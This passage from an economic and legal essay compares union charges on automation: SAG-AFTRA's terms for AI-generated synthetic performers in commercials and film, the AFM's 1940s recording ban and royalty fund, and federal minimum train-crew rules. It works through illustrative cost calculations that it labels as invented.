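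The definition excludes a talking cartoon dog, which seems right, since nobody takes it for an actor. It also excludes a lifelike AI-generated woman who speaks with a real actor's voice. An advertiser could generate her face and body, hire someone to record her lines at the off-camera rate, and apparently owe nothing for the on-camera role. The voice actor would still have work, but at a lower rate than an on-camera actor.

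Under the commercials contract, advertisers who put a real performer's name, photograph or recording into the prompt need that performer's consent and must pay at least one session fee. They then owe nothing more under the AI section, either to the performer or to the benefit plans. The clause probably exists to protect performers from unauthorized imitation, but it also means that an advertiser who finds a willing performer may pay far less than one whose prompt doesn't use a real performer.

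### The charge in commercials

When a synthetic performer appears in a commercial with at least one human principal on camera, the advertiser owes one and a half session fees, benefit contributions, and the use and holding fees that a human in the role would have earned. The advertiser pays this money to the union's health and pension plans within 30 days of the first airing, and the plans report the commercial, the role and the amount to the union.

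The money helps performers as a group, but the actor who would have had the role may receive none of it. The health plan covers only members who earn enough to qualify, and TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026) reports that the 2026 film contract raises this threshold by 1 percent a year. An actor who loses a role to a synthetic performer loses both the pay and its credit toward health coverage. The musicians' union of the 1940s, by contrast, used its fund to hire musicians.

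A commercial that runs for a year on streaming platforms has a use fee of $10,000 under the contract. A rough estimate again assumes that a session fee is $800, that the advertiser may credit one session fee toward the use fee, and that benefit contributions are 23.5 percent. It leaves out holding fees. On these assumptions, a human performer costs $12,350 in pay and contributions. A synthetic performer costs $12,844, or $494 more, the same margin as for a digital replica. The true margin may be larger, because the contract explicitly allows the credit for replicas but doesn't mention it for synthetics.

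The charge may also be much smaller, because the wording is ambiguous. The advertiser owes "1.5 session fees and contributions" based on those fees and on the use and holding fees. On a narrow reading, the advertiser pays only the 23.5 percent contribution on the use fee, not the fee itself, and the charge would be $3,832. The broader reading is more plausible, since the same clause refers to the "economic equivalent" of a human's pay, including use. Still, an advertiser would save about $9,000 per role under the narrow reading, which is a reason to argue for it.

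The drafting also leaves unclear whether an advertiser owes the charge when it uses a synthetic for reasons other than economy. Advertisers may not use synthetics "primarily or materially for reasons of economy", and one who does so owes the equivalent of a human's pay. The session-fee formula comes directly after that sentence, so an advertiser with a purely artistic reason might argue that it owes nothing. Marcus and colleagues, who negotiated for the advertisers, describe the charge without any such limit, which suggests that both sides understood it to apply to any synthetic that appears with a human.

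If that is right, the ban on saving money adds little. An advertiser who breaks it owes roughly what it would have owed anyway.

### When every performer is synthetic

Advertisers may generally use synthetics only in commercials that also have human principals. The exception is a commercial with only synthetics in it, for which the advertiser and the union must negotiate in good faith over the contribution, "if any". The contract sets no minimum contribution and no default amount if the talks fail.

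Suppose the streaming commercial has two on-camera roles. Filming costs $20,000 if any human appears, adding one synthetic performer to the footage costs $2,000, and generating the whole commercial costs $5,000. These production costs are invented.

| Cast | Pay, contributions and charges | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | $24,700 | $20,000 | $44,700 |
| One human, one synthetic | $25,194 | $22,000 | $47,194 |
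| Two synthetics, no contribution | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Two synthetics, usual charge for each | $25,688 | $5,000 | $30,688 |

Replacing one of the two actors with a synthetic performer costs the advertiser $2,494 more than hiring both. Replacing the second actor as well saves $42,194 compared with the mixed cast, if the union gets no contribution. Of that saving, $12,844 is the charge on the first synthetic performer, which the advertiser no longer owes once the cast has no humans. On paper, the contract gives advertisers a financial incentive to make all-synthetic commercials, partly by making mixed casts expensive.

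Closing the gap would not always change the outcome. In the table, two synthetics are $14,012 cheaper than two humans even with the usual charge on each, because the advertiser doesn't have to film anything. The gap matters most when filming is cheap. If filming cost $5,000 instead of $20,000, two humans would cost $29,700. That is slightly less than two synthetics with the usual charge, but nearly $25,000 more than two synthetics without it.

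The union has some leverage here, because negotiation takes time that an advertiser with a fixed launch date may not have. The ban on using synthetic performers to save money also seems to apply to all-synthetic commercials. Cost only has to be a material reason for using them, so the union could claim a human performer's pay for each role. It would have to prove that cost was such a reason, but in a dispute the advertiser must let it inspect the relevant production records.

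The rules are less clear for a commercial with a synthetic performer on screen and a human narrator, a common format that is cheap to produce. The duty to negotiate may not apply because the commercial isn't exclusively synthetic, and the formula may not apply because no human principal appears on camera.

The union probably left the all-synthetic case open because its bargaining power there is limited, though the contract gives no reason. Advertisers sign with SAG-AFTRA largely because they want its members. A company that makes only all-synthetic commercials doesn't need them and can decline to sign. The union has more power over an advertiser that still hires actors for its other commercials, but a high fixed charge would give that advertiser a reason to send its synthetic work to an agency outside the contract. An open-ended negotiation keeps the advertiser talking to the union but doesn't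 guarantee a price.

### The end of the Tilly tax

Talks on the new film and television contract began on February 9, 2026 and paused on March 15, according to *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026) from the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. During the pause, Crabtree-Ireland defended the tax at a labor summit in Washington. "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans," he said, as Swezey reported. Talks resumed on April 27 and produced a deal without the tax on May 2.

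Under the expected proposal, a producer would have paid into a compensation fund whatever a union member would have earned in the synthetic performer's role. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the payment was a nonstarter because the studios had no actual plans to use synthetic performers. Studios have generally resisted contract terms for technology without a record of use, and this resistance contributed to the impasse over AI that led to the 2023 strike.

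A studio that never uses a synthetic would never owe the tax, so refusing it makes more sense if the studio thinks it may want synthetics before the contract expires in 2030. But studios may have other reasons to refuse. A price agreed before anybody knows how they will use the technology may turn out badly wrong, and other unions might ask for the same thing. The other 2026 deals fit the concern about other unions. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) compares the actors' contract with those of the writers and directors. The writers got meetings and notice when a studio licenses their scripts for AI training, and the directors got authority over AI-generated footage and a training program paid for by employers. It mentions no charge for using AI in place of a writer or director.

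The union's leaders argued that the condition would discourage the use of synthetic performers about as well as a tax. In France 24's *Hollywood studios and actors' union find common ground on AI* (2026), Crabtree-Ireland conceded that it was not a complete ban but called it "a very strong disincentive".

The union's other gains in the deal included higher pension contributions and a merger of its two pension plans. The studios got a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union accepted the extra year only after employers made it worthwhile. Neither side has said what, if anything, the union got specifically for dropping the tax.

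Members ratified the contract on June 4. The vote was 91.4 percent in favor on a turnout of 19.3 percent (Screen Daily, 2026), so about 18 percent of eligible members voted yes. The vote covered the whole contract, so someone who disliked the AI terms could have voted yes mainly for the pension merger. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026) reports that critics in the union told their colleagues that the new test was too vague to hold up and that studios would probe its limits. It also reports that the union cannot strike over AI until 2030.

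### The value test

The 2023 film contract already required a producer to notify the union and bargain before using a synthetic. The 2026 contract adds a schedule for the bargaining and a standard for judging the result. Producers agree to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They also say they do not intend to put a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

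On its face, the value test is stricter than full parity because it requires b, the synthetic's extra value, to be significantly above zero rather than just above zero, however much money the synthetic saves. If a synthetic costs 80 less than an actor and is worth 5 more, a producer facing a tax of 80 would use it, but an arbitrator applying the value test might well find an improvement of 5 too small.

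The test depends on what counts as value, and insiders told TheWrap that the contract doesn't define the phrase. A producer might argue that the money saved on actors paid for better effects and so improved the film. The commercials contract rules out this argument by naming cost savings as an improper reason. The film terms, as summarized by the Association of Talent Agents, contain no similar exclusion. If arbitrators count savings as value, the test could be much weaker than a tax.

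The producer must also show that the synthetic performer offers significant value compared with what a digital replica could do. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" between what the two technologies can do. If he's right, very few synthetic performers should meet this requirement, because the producer could nearly always copy a consenting actor and get the same shot. He allowed for an exception when the character is meant to be synthetic in the story.

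The main practical advantages of a synthetic over a replica are that a studio doesn't need anyone's consent or have to pay anyone, and no performer can refuse a scene. According to the association's summary, the 2026 strike clause covers only replicas, so it doesn't clearly stop a studio from using synthetics in a future strike. If an arbitrator counted this control over the performance as "value to the motion picture", it would defeat the purpose of the test, but the phrase doesn't rule that out.

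The comparison also ranks humans and replicas ahead of synthetic performers. For the union this is a clear improvement, since a replica's owner can refuse and gets paid. For an actor hoping to be cast, it may make no difference whether the part goes to Tilly Norwood or to a replica of someone more famous.

### A known price or an unknown liability

If bargaining fails and the union thinks a producer broke the commitments, the union can seek damages in arbitration. Those damages are not necessarily limited to what a human would have earned. Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that "uncertainty is itself a deterrent," because a company takes a risk when it bets that an arbitrator will agree with it.

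Whether the risk deters more than a tax depends on the numbers. Write m for the cost of waiting and bargaining, p for the chance that the arbitrator sides with the union, and D for the damages. For a producer who cares only about the average outcome, the rule adds

t = m + pD.

If an actor would have earned $20,000, the Tilly tax would have set t at $20,000. With m at $3,000 and p at 40 percent, the condition adds $11,000 if the arbitrator awards the actor's pay and $27,000 if the award is three times that. The two designs deter equally when the award, D, is $42,500, a little over twice the actor's pay. Because damages are open-ended, the condition could deter much less or much more than the tax. If arbitrators usually award only the actor's pay, a producer would be better off under the condition unless it was nearly sure to lose.

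Producers also differ in how much risk they will accept. A small company with one film might avoid a modest chance of a large award against it, even when the average cost is low. A studio that makes dozens of films can absorb one loss, and may even want to fight a case to find out what the rules allow.

After a few awards, everybody will know more about p and D. That could strengthen or weaken the rule, but the deterrent effect of uncertainty will shrink either way. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, expects discussions over real projects to lay the groundwork for more concrete terms in the next contract. That is a reasonable way to write rules for a new technology, but it means the first few cases could settle the question for everyone else, and the union can't choose which producer brings them.

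The union estimates that the process takes a month. That is a serious delay for a producer who decides during filming to replace a character, but it hardly matters to one who gives notice six months ahead.

The designs also differ in which synthetics they burden. A tax takes the same amount for a cheap synthetic playing a waiter as for a character no human could play. Under the value test, p should be high for the waiter and close to zero for the impossible character, so the rule falls mainly on synthetics that do little besides save money. That is better targeted if the aim is to stop producers from replacing actors to cut costs. But a synthetic that passes the test brings in nothing for the benefit plans unless the union bargains for a payment. The union also has to argue each case, whereas a tax applies by default.

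A union with limited staff can manage to bargain over five synthetic performers a year. If studios proposed five hundred, the union might have to let most of them through or settle on a standard price, which would amount to a Tilly tax after all.

### What producers have done since

No study appears to isolate the effect of either contract on the use of synthetic performers, and there is no public count of their use on which to base one. The available evidence consists of contract terms, statements by people with a stake in the outcome, and a few prominent characters such as Tilly Norwood. Norwood's fame shows that a company was willing to promote a synthetic actress, but it is very little evidence of how many roles synthetic performers have taken or whether a union charge affected any of them.

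For films, the most direct evidence is still the studio sources' claim in May 2026 that synthetics were hypothetical. They had a motive to say so, since this was their argument against the tax. But if they were right, there was little use of synthetics for the value test to reduce when it took effect in July. By December, the terms had been in force for only five months. Producers send their notices to the union, so a lack of news about notices or arbitration would be weak evidence that nobody had tried to use a synthetic.

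The charge for synthetic performers in commercials has been in place longer, since SAG-AFTRA members approved that contract on May 21, 2025 (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). The benefit plans' reports could show how many synthetics appear in mixed casts, with the role and the amount paid for each. The union and the advertisers' committee also agreed to meet during the contract to review information on the use of generative AI. Neither the reports nor the meetings would cover commercials by advertisers who never signed the contract.

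Synthetic work would most obviously move to those unsigned advertisers. The contract doesn't cover a local business that generates its own spokesperson, or a foreign producer that employs no American union actors. But growth in synthetic advertising outside the contract wouldn't be enough to prove that the charge had redirected work there. Many small advertisers never hired union actors, and their synthetic performers may replace stock footage, a nonunion actor or no one. Proving redirection would require tracing particular accounts or campaigns to show that a signed advertiser would have made the commercial itself without the charge.

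Disclosure laws can cover some of this work. SAG-AFTRA supported a California bill, SB 1050, that would require a disclaimer when an advertisement uses a synthetic performer, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has signed a similar bill. Unlike a union charge, a disclaimer requirement applies to advertisers who haven't signed a union contract. A disclaimer adds almost nothing to the cost of a synthetic performer, but it affects b if audiences trust an advertisement less once they know that the person in it isn't real. If audiences don't care, it won't affect the decision to automate.

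Film and television union coverage is weaker for micro-dramas, which are short serials made for viewing upright on a phone. Studios now make them under separate new media terms, with negotiable pay and fewer protections than usual, according to the Association of Talent Agents. If studios start producing micro-dramas on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask to discuss terms. If the talks fail, its only stated remedy is to publish recommendations for performers who negotiate on their own. A charge based on human pay would be hard to set for a format with no minimum pay, and a month of bargaining could be a long time for something studios make quickly and cheaply. Synthetics may therefore spread first in micro-dramas, but this is a prediction from the incentives that no count yet supports.

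The union is still extending its AI terms to other fields. Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, reported in October that members would vote on a television animation deal with expanded AI protections. Wider coverage leaves producers fewer places to move synthetic work, but it doesn't affect companies that hire no union performers.

Researchers could test whether the charge in the commercials contract influences advertisers. If it does, advertisers who signed should rarely pair one synthetic performer with one human, because that costs more than hiring two humans or generating both. They should mostly use all-human or all-synthetic casts. Advertisers who didn't sign face no charge and should mix the two more freely. Researchers could classify the casts in a sample of commercials from both groups and compare them with commercials from before May 2025.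 If mixed casts are equally rare in both groups, the reason is probably artistic or technical. If they are rare only among advertisers who signed, and all-synthetic casts are unusually common there, the gap in the contract is probably pushing advertisers to replace the whole cast.

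## Recorded music and the musicians' fund of the 1940s

It is too early to know what the charge on synthetic performers in commercials will do, but American musicians won a charge on their own substitute, recorded music, more than eighty years ago. From 1943, record companies paid the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) a royalty on each record sold, which the union spent hiring musicians for free public concerts. To get the royalty, its members had refused to make records. The case therefore includes both a recording ban and a cost-parity rule, and most of the famous effects came from the ban.

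### How recordings displaced players

Silent films needed live music, and the better theaters hired orchestras to play it. Once the music came with the film, most of those players were no longer needed. James Petrillo, the AFM's president, told a Senate subcommittee in January 1943 that theaters had employed 22,000 musicians before film sound and had about 4,000 left. Three hundred players in Hollywood made the music for some 17,000 theaters. His testimony appears in *Petrillo Hearing Before Senate Sub-Committee* (1943), a set of excerpts selected by the National Association of Broadcasters, the union's main opponent.

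Radio and records had a similar effect. Petrillo counted 201 network stations with no musicians on the payroll. He guessed that about 240 players in twenty well-known bands made the records, which were selling at a rate of 120 million a year. Recording paid those players well. Musicians' income from records and transcriptions (recordings made for broadcast) rose from about $600,000 in 1935 to $3 million in 1941.

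The union's figures on unemployment are weaker. In the three days before the hearing, the union surveyed 29 of its local branches and found that only 11,703 of their 66,335 members worked full-time as musicians. But many of the others had different jobs, and the union's president had reported in 1940 that half the members did not depend entirely on music for a living. One senator argued that records also created work, because they made songs popular and local bands then played them. He read out figures showing that Americans had founded 84 symphony orchestras since 1930, compared with 55 in the decade before. Petrillo declined to comment. The theater losses are hard to dispute, but nobody at the hearing could say how many jobs records had eliminated.

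### From the ban to the royalty

The union first put pressure on radio stations. In 1937 it threatened to halt all recording, and stations agreed to spend an additional $2 million on staff musicians, according to a history by the American Federation of Musicians. The Justice Department later ruled the agreement illegal. On August 1, 1942, AFM members stopped making commercial records but kept playing at concerts and on the radio. Petrillo had made no demands of the record companies, and when senators asked what he wanted, he kept answering that he wanted more work.

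The ban was meant to lower b, the value of the machine's work in the adoption condition. Old records would go stale, and advertisers who wanted new songs would have to hire live players. Petrillo thought this would produce plenty of work in two or three years. After six months he could name one radio singer who had moved from transcriptions to a live program, and a few Chicago bands that started earlier in the evening. He didn't think it was "enough of a gain to speak about." The Music Performance Trust Fund (2022), which descends from the union's fund, says in its history that live radio work increased. Petrillo's admission is more convincing for the early months, since he had good reason to claim success, but the shortage of new songs may have created more work later.

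The union proposed a royalty in February 1943. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the AFM alone would control, according to AFM Local 802's *The Silence Was Deafening*. Decca gave in that September and many smaller companies followed, but RCA Victor and Columbia held out until November 1944. By then the government was lifting its wartime limits on shellac, which was used to make records, and the two companies feared that Decca would flood the market, according to worldhistory.us.

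RCA Victor and Columbia Records had resisted the royalty for so long partly because their owners, the Radio Corporation of America and CBS, also ran radio networks and expected it to spread to broadcasting. The worry about precedent was reasonable. Stone (1944), in *Victorious Caesar Petrillo Talks; Hollywood Waits*, reported that the cartoonists' union was asking Disney for 20 percent of the rentals from reissued films. The union's attorney thought Petrillo's victory made the claim more plausible.

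### The royalty and the price of a band

The royalty ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 25-cent record to two cents on a $2 record, or about 1 percent of the retail price. The trust fund's history gives the rate as 2.5 percent of gross sales. Both figures can be right if the companies received about 40 percent of what customers paid.

Live music cost far more. The later trust spent nearly $16 million on 147,000 performances in its first ten years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum* (1959). That is about $109 per performance for a band of nine.

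Suppose a bar that already has a phonograph buys 40 records at $1 each instead of hiring such a band for an evening. It saves $69. If the record companies pass on the whole royalty, it makes up 40 cents of the $40, so without it the bar would save $69.40. The next evening, the bar can play the same records and save the full $109. To bring the cost of records close to the cost of a band, the union would have needed a charge for each play. The Tilly tax, by comparison, would have equaled everything the actor would have earned.

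The royalty gave bars and radio stations almost no reason to hire a band, but it mattered more to the record companies. If musicians earned $3 million from 120 million records, the companies were paying them at most 2.5 cents a record. A royalty of half a cent on a 50-cent record therefore raised the cost of using union musicians by at least a fifth, which could have given a company some reason to record without them.

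### What the law allowed

A charge for each play would have fallen on radio stations, which chose between records and live players every day. In April 1946, the U.S. Congress made such a charge very hard to win by passing the Lea Act, often called the Petrillo Act. The act made it a crime to coerce a broadcaster into hiring more people than it needed or paying for work not done. It also prohibited coercing anyone to pay an "exaction" for making or using recordings intended for broadcast. A union could still enforce a lawful contract, but its leaders risked a year in prison if it struck for a charge on each play. In *United States v. Petrillo* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the clause on unneeded employees, although Petrillo was later acquitted.

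The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 threatened the royalty. Section 302 bars employers from paying money to a union that represents their employees, with exceptions such as jointly run welfare funds. The record companies stopped paying at the end of 1947. The musicians stopped recording the next day, and this second ban lasted until December 1948.

The settlement kept the royalty but sent it to an independent trustee. The companies chose Samuel Rosenbaum, a Philadelphia lawyer who had run a radio station and bargained against the AFM on behalf of broadcasters, and Petrillo accepted their choice. The trustee had to spend the money on free concerts and pay musicians the local union scale, whether or not they belonged to the union.

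The AFM still had considerable influence. Its locals recommended concerts, its representative certified each one, and it could suspend its labor agreement with any company that stopped paying the trust. When stockholders sued to end the payments, the district court found that the trustee made his own decisions and that the arrangement was legal. In practice, nearly all the money went to union members, and by mid-1958 nonmembers had received only $288,146, or about 2 percent.

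Another part of Taft-Hartley prohibits unions from forcing employers to pay for work that nobody performs. The House of Representatives had passed a broader version that also outlawed strikes for any "tax or exaction" on using a machine. That ban would have covered the record royalty and probably later charges such as container royalties at the ports, but Congress left it out of the final act.

Even the narrower rule prohibited very little. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. Gamble Enterprises, Inc.* (1953) concerned a theater in Akron, Ohio, that had dropped its regular orchestra around 1940. Until 1947, whenever a traveling band appeared, the theater paid local musicians the union minimum even though they didn't play. After Taft-Hartley, the union asked instead that they play overtures, intermissions and music for the departing audience. The theater didn't want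 this either, but the Court held that the union could demand it because the musicians were offering to do real work. The theater could refuse, but the union could then keep traveling bands from playing there, and it did so.

In a companion case, *American Newspaper Publishers Association v. Labor Board*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a union to require plainly useless work. Newspapers could print an advertisement from a cardboard mold made at another paper, without setting any type. The printers' union had won the right to set the same advertisement again, and the paper usually melted down the new type afterward. This work, known as "bogus," took 2 to 5 percent of the printers' time and cost about $5,000 a year at a Rochester newspaper and $150,000 at the *New York Times*. Justice Tom Clark objected that the law would have forbidden paying the printers to stay home but allowed paying them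 to waste labor and lead.

Bogus comes much closer to full parity than the record royalty does. If a mold saved an hour of typesetting, the newspaper still eventually paid for that hour. Newspapers used the molds anyway, and the molds were nearly free. Printers had from four days to three weeks to set the duplicate, so the advertisement could run immediately, and they did the work in slack periods, when some of them might otherwise have been idle. The rule preserved work for printers without keeping the technology out, much as railroads switched to diesel engines while still employing firemen on them. Publishers who set the original advertisement liked the rule because it imposed a similar cost on their competitors.

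### What happened to recording

The first ban delayed new recordings by about 13 months at Decca and by more than two years at RCA Victor and Columbia. Only instrumentalists could join the AFM at the time, as Phil Schaap Jazz's *Coleman Hawkins 1943-44 Recordings* notes, so companies recorded singers and vocal groups without a band during the ban. They also reissued older material. Attempts to record in Cuba and Mexico failed.

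The Saturday Evening Post's *The Music Wars of the 1940s* (2022) links the ban to the rise of the solo singer and the fall of the big bands. The ban probably contributed, since singers could release new records and bands couldn't. But the armed forces had also taken 18 percent of the union's members by early 1943, which must have made big bands harder to keep together.

Some recording moved to smaller companies. After Decca settled, independent jazz labels such as Savoy and Keynote rushed to record, according to DownBeat (2024). Many were new businesses that accepted the union's terms while the two largest companies were still refusing. They recorded established players like Coleman Hawkins and newcomers like Charlie Parker. Indiana Public Media's *The 1942 Recording Ban and Today* explains that the historian Scott DeVeaux doubts the common claim that the ban caused the lack of records of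 the earliest bebop, the style Parker helped create, because companies short of shellac were unlikely to have recorded it anyway.

Accounts conflict on how record sales changed during the ban. The trust fund's history describes an industry in free fall by the summer of 1943, whereas the University of Oregon's *World War II and the ASCAP and Musicians Strikes* says that sales rose during the war from 127 million records in 1941. Fewer new recordings would not necessarily have reduced sales right away, because the companies had stockpiled unreleased music before the ban and could keep selling old records. Shellac was also rationed, so sales figures can't isolate the ban's effect.

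There is little sign that the royalty delayed or redirected anything. RCA Victor had an orchestra in the studio the day after it signed, and Columbia followed six hours later. If the royalty had made union musicians too expensive, the companies could have kept recording singers alone. More than six hundred labels signed after the first ban, according to Jacobin's *When Musicians Went on Strike — and Won* (2022), which is sympathetic to the union. By mid-1958, 1,668 companies had signed the 1948 trust agreements and 2,258 had signed those of 1954. Only 717 signed both, so many of the earlier companies had closed or stopped recording with union musicians, but the royalty did not keep new ones from replacing them.

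So many companies paid the royalty that there is no good comparison group. It may have prevented a few marginally profitable records, but a charge of 1 percent is unlikely to have done much more. The royalty mainly gave musicians a share of the proceeds from a technology that spread as it would have without the charge.

### What the fund did for live work

The share was small. Petrillo had predicted $4 million a year, but the first fund collected about $4.5 million in total before payments stopped at the end of 1947. The trust then received more than $23 million over ten years. Joseph Padway, the union's lawyer, had told the senators that $15 million could put 15,000 musicians to work at $1,200 to $1,500 a year. (At those wages it would have paid for between 10,000 and 12,500.)

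The union's history calls the fund the largest single employer of live musicians, but that reflects how scattered the work was as much as the fund's size. The trustee made about 135,000 payments a year, averaging $12. That was roughly one engagement per member per year, based on the union's 1943 membership of 138,000. At Padway's lower wage, the $1.6 million the trustee spent in an average year would have supported about 1,300 full-time jobs, compared with the 18,000 that had disappeared from theaters. Some of the concerts presumably replaced ones that a town or charity would have paid for, so the real gain was even smaller.

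The trust also spread its money thinly. The 1948 agreements divided it among 654 areas, and 444 of them received less than $1,000, enough for about nine concerts. All About Jazz's *How 1948 Changed Everything* describes how radio stations, theaters, bars and restaurants needed fewer and fewer live musicians. The royalty gave those businesses no reason to hire musicians back, because playing records still cost them next to nothing.

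## Minimum train crews

A railroad that must run every train with two people has to keep paying the second person even after it buys equipment that could do the job. By contrast, a bar that bought records in the 1940s could stop hiring bands and keep nearly all of the savings. If the second person costs 100 and the machine costs 20, the mandate adds that 100 to the cost of automating (t = 100). The railroad then pays 120 for work it used to get for 100, so it buys the machine only if the machine is worth more than 20 for some other reason, such as preventing accidents or saving fuel.

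### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman fed the fire and watched the boiler. Diesel locomotives don't run on steam, but in 1937 the railroads agreed with the firemen's union to keep a fireman on all but the smallest diesels. The union argued that a second person in the cab could watch for signals and take over if the engineer collapsed.

The agreement lasted 27 years. The railroads began trying to end it in 1959, and a presidential commission largely took their side in 1962. The next year, with a national strike about to begin, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration. The arbitrators allowed railroads to eliminate about 90 percent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service, starting in 1964, but protected men with many years of service. Their award expired in 1966, and the dispute resumed. Under a 1972 settlement, most of the remaining jobs disappeared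 as firemen retired or became engineers.

Railroads replaced nearly all of their steam locomotives with diesels between the end of World War II and 1960, while the agreement requiring a fireman on diesels was fully in force. The fireman's wage hardly affected the choice, since a railroad that kept its steam locomotives had to pay a fireman too. If a fireman cost $20 per trip, and everything else cost $100 with steam and $60 with diesel, switching would save $40 under the agreement and $60 without it. Diesels also saved some labor under the agreement, because one engineer and one fireman could control several coupled units, whereas a second steam locomotive needed its own crew.

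A saving of 60 might have led the railroads to switch to diesels somewhat sooner. But wartime limits on building diesels, and the years of use left in newer steam engines, probably delayed the switch more than the requirement to keep firemen did.

### From five people to two

The average crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), a decision on the current crew rule by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. After removing firemen, the railroads removed brakemen. For example, a radio device on the last car could report brake pressure to the locomotive, so nobody had to ride in a caboose. The two people left are the engineer, who drives, and the conductor, who is in charge of the train, keeps track of its cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns.

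Positive train control (PTC) is the technology that might replace the conductor. It brakes a train automatically before it can hit another train, derail from speeding, enter a work zone without permission or run through a switch left in the wrong position. Congress ordered railroads to install PTC on many main lines, and they finished at the end of 2020. Because the railroad has already paid for PTC, c for a one-person crew includes only whatever else the railroad needs to do without the conductor.

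The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024), which announced the final rule, describes plans that several large railroads had by 2022 to move conductors off trains. Union Pacific wanted to put conductors in road vehicles, call them "expeditors" and have each one help whichever train in the area needed it. Norfolk Southern and BNSF had similar ideas. As an invented example, suppose four expeditors could replace ten conductors, and each worker costs $120,000 a year. The railroad would save $720,000 a year. If it also had to keep the ten conductors on board, it would instead spend an extra $480,000 a year on the expeditors. Union Pacific did plan to keep conductors on the trains in the first phase, but only as a trial.

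This arrangement, unlike a diesel locomotive, appeals to railroads mainly because it saves wages, so a staffing mandate should affect it much more.

### How the federal rule came about

In July 2013, an engineer working alone parked an oil train for the night above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, without setting enough hand brakes. The train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people. The next month, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety in the United States, asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety, but the committee's working group couldn't agree.

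The FRA proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019, saying it had no evidence that one-person crews were less safe. It also tried to override state laws that required larger crews. The Ninth Circuit threw out the withdrawal in 2021. FreightWaves' *US Circuit Court rejects FRA’s actions on train crew size* reported the judges' objection that the agency had gone from proposing a minimum of two to imposing a maximum of one without the required notice. The FRA started again in 2022, received about 13,500 comments, over 98.5 percent of them in favor, and issued the current rule in April 2024.

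### What the rule requires

The federal regulation *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (eCFR, 2024) requires every train to have at least two crew members unless an exception applies. The second crew member can ride outside the cab if able to talk directly to the engineer, and can step off the train when the work requires it.

The rule doesn't apply to trains that a worker drives by remote control or to certain tourist and passenger trains. It also doesn't apply to trains loading or unloading at a mine or plant if they go no faster than 10 miles an hour on track closed off from the rest of the network. Maintenance trains of up to 4,000 tons, helper locomotives and locomotives moving without cars may run with one person under some basic safety conditions.

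For ordinary freight, the requirements depend on the railroad's size and on whether the train carries the most dangerous materials. Even a single carload of certain security-sensitive chemicals, for instance, counts as carrying them.

| Freight operation | May it use a crew of one? | Wage saving |
|---|---|---|
| Regional or short-line railroad, no listed materials | Yes, after written notice | Kept, less the cost of safety measures |
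| Regional or short-line railroad, listed materials, crew of one since at least June 2022 | Yes, after written notice | Kept, less the cost of safety measures |
| Regional or short-line railroad, new one-person service with listed materials | Only with special approval | None before approval |
| Largest railroads, any freight | Only with special approval | None before approval |

A railroad that uses the notice route doesn't have to wait for an answer, but it needs a working radio, a plan for accidents and crew illness, and an alerter, which stops the train if the engineer stops responding. An alerter costs far less than a second employee, so for most small railroads the rule is at most a weak form of partial parity.

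Special approval takes much longer. The railroad has to list every task in running the train, assign each one to a person or a machine, identify the hazards of removing the second crew member, and show that the operation, with its precautions, would be "as safe or safer" than with two. The FRA publishes the petition for comment and normally decides within 120 days, but if it doesn't, the petition stays pending and the railroad keeps its second crew member. A railroad that gets approval must report its accidents, rule violations and lost radio contacts every year, and the agency can reopen the case.

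### How a conditional mandate differs

The FRA's rule requires a railroad to keep the second crew member until it proves that it can run the train safely with one person, after which it keeps the whole wage saving. This gives the railroad a financial reason to make one-person trains safer. An unconditional mandate wouldn't, because the second person would stay no matter how good the technology got. Neither would a tax, since it would be the same for a safe machine and a dangerous one.

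The FRA's 2022 proposal would have banned one-person crews on trains carrying the listed materials, with some exceptions. Union Pacific told the agency that it would abandon its expeditor plan under such a ban because it couldn't sort trains by cargo. The final rule instead lets railroads seek approval for one-person crews on those trains too. The FRA also expects the rule to override state crew laws, so it may have made one-person crews easier to introduce in states with stricter laws.

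All this matters only if railroads can get approval, and they told the court that the standard was "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". But even a small chance of approval could justify a petition. In the example above, a railroad saves $720,000 a year, or $7.2 million over ten years. If a petition costs $500,000 to prepare, it is worth filing when the chance of success is above about 7 percent.

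At least one railroad, First Coast Railroad, a short line in Florida and Georgia, has petitioned for a crew of one. Its letter was dated May 8, 2025, according to the FRA's notice, so on the normal timetable it would have had a decision by early September. But the FRA didn't publish the petition until April 14, 2026, over eleven months after the letter. PolicyRisk's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026) gives May 14 as the deadline for comments. The railroad may have caused some of the delay by filing an incomplete petition. Still, at $120,000 a year, keeping a conductor for those eleven months would have cost about $110,000 per job.

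PolicyRisk also lists a similar petition from Georgia Central Railway. Both railroads belong to Genesee & Wyoming, a holding company that owns many short lines and could reuse a successful petition elsewhere. A short line needs special approval only for a new operation with the listed materials, so the cargo is probably the only reason these trains need a second person on board.

There is no public sign yet that the FRA has granted any petition. When the Eleventh Circuit's judges argued in August over whether railroads could really get approval, neither side cited a petition that the agency had approved or refused. But two years is a short time, and the large railroads had a reason not to file petitions while asking a court to strike down the rule, since a successful one would have undercut their claim that approval was impossible.

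### Whether a second person makes trains safer

Six railroads and two trade associations challenged the rule. On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one.

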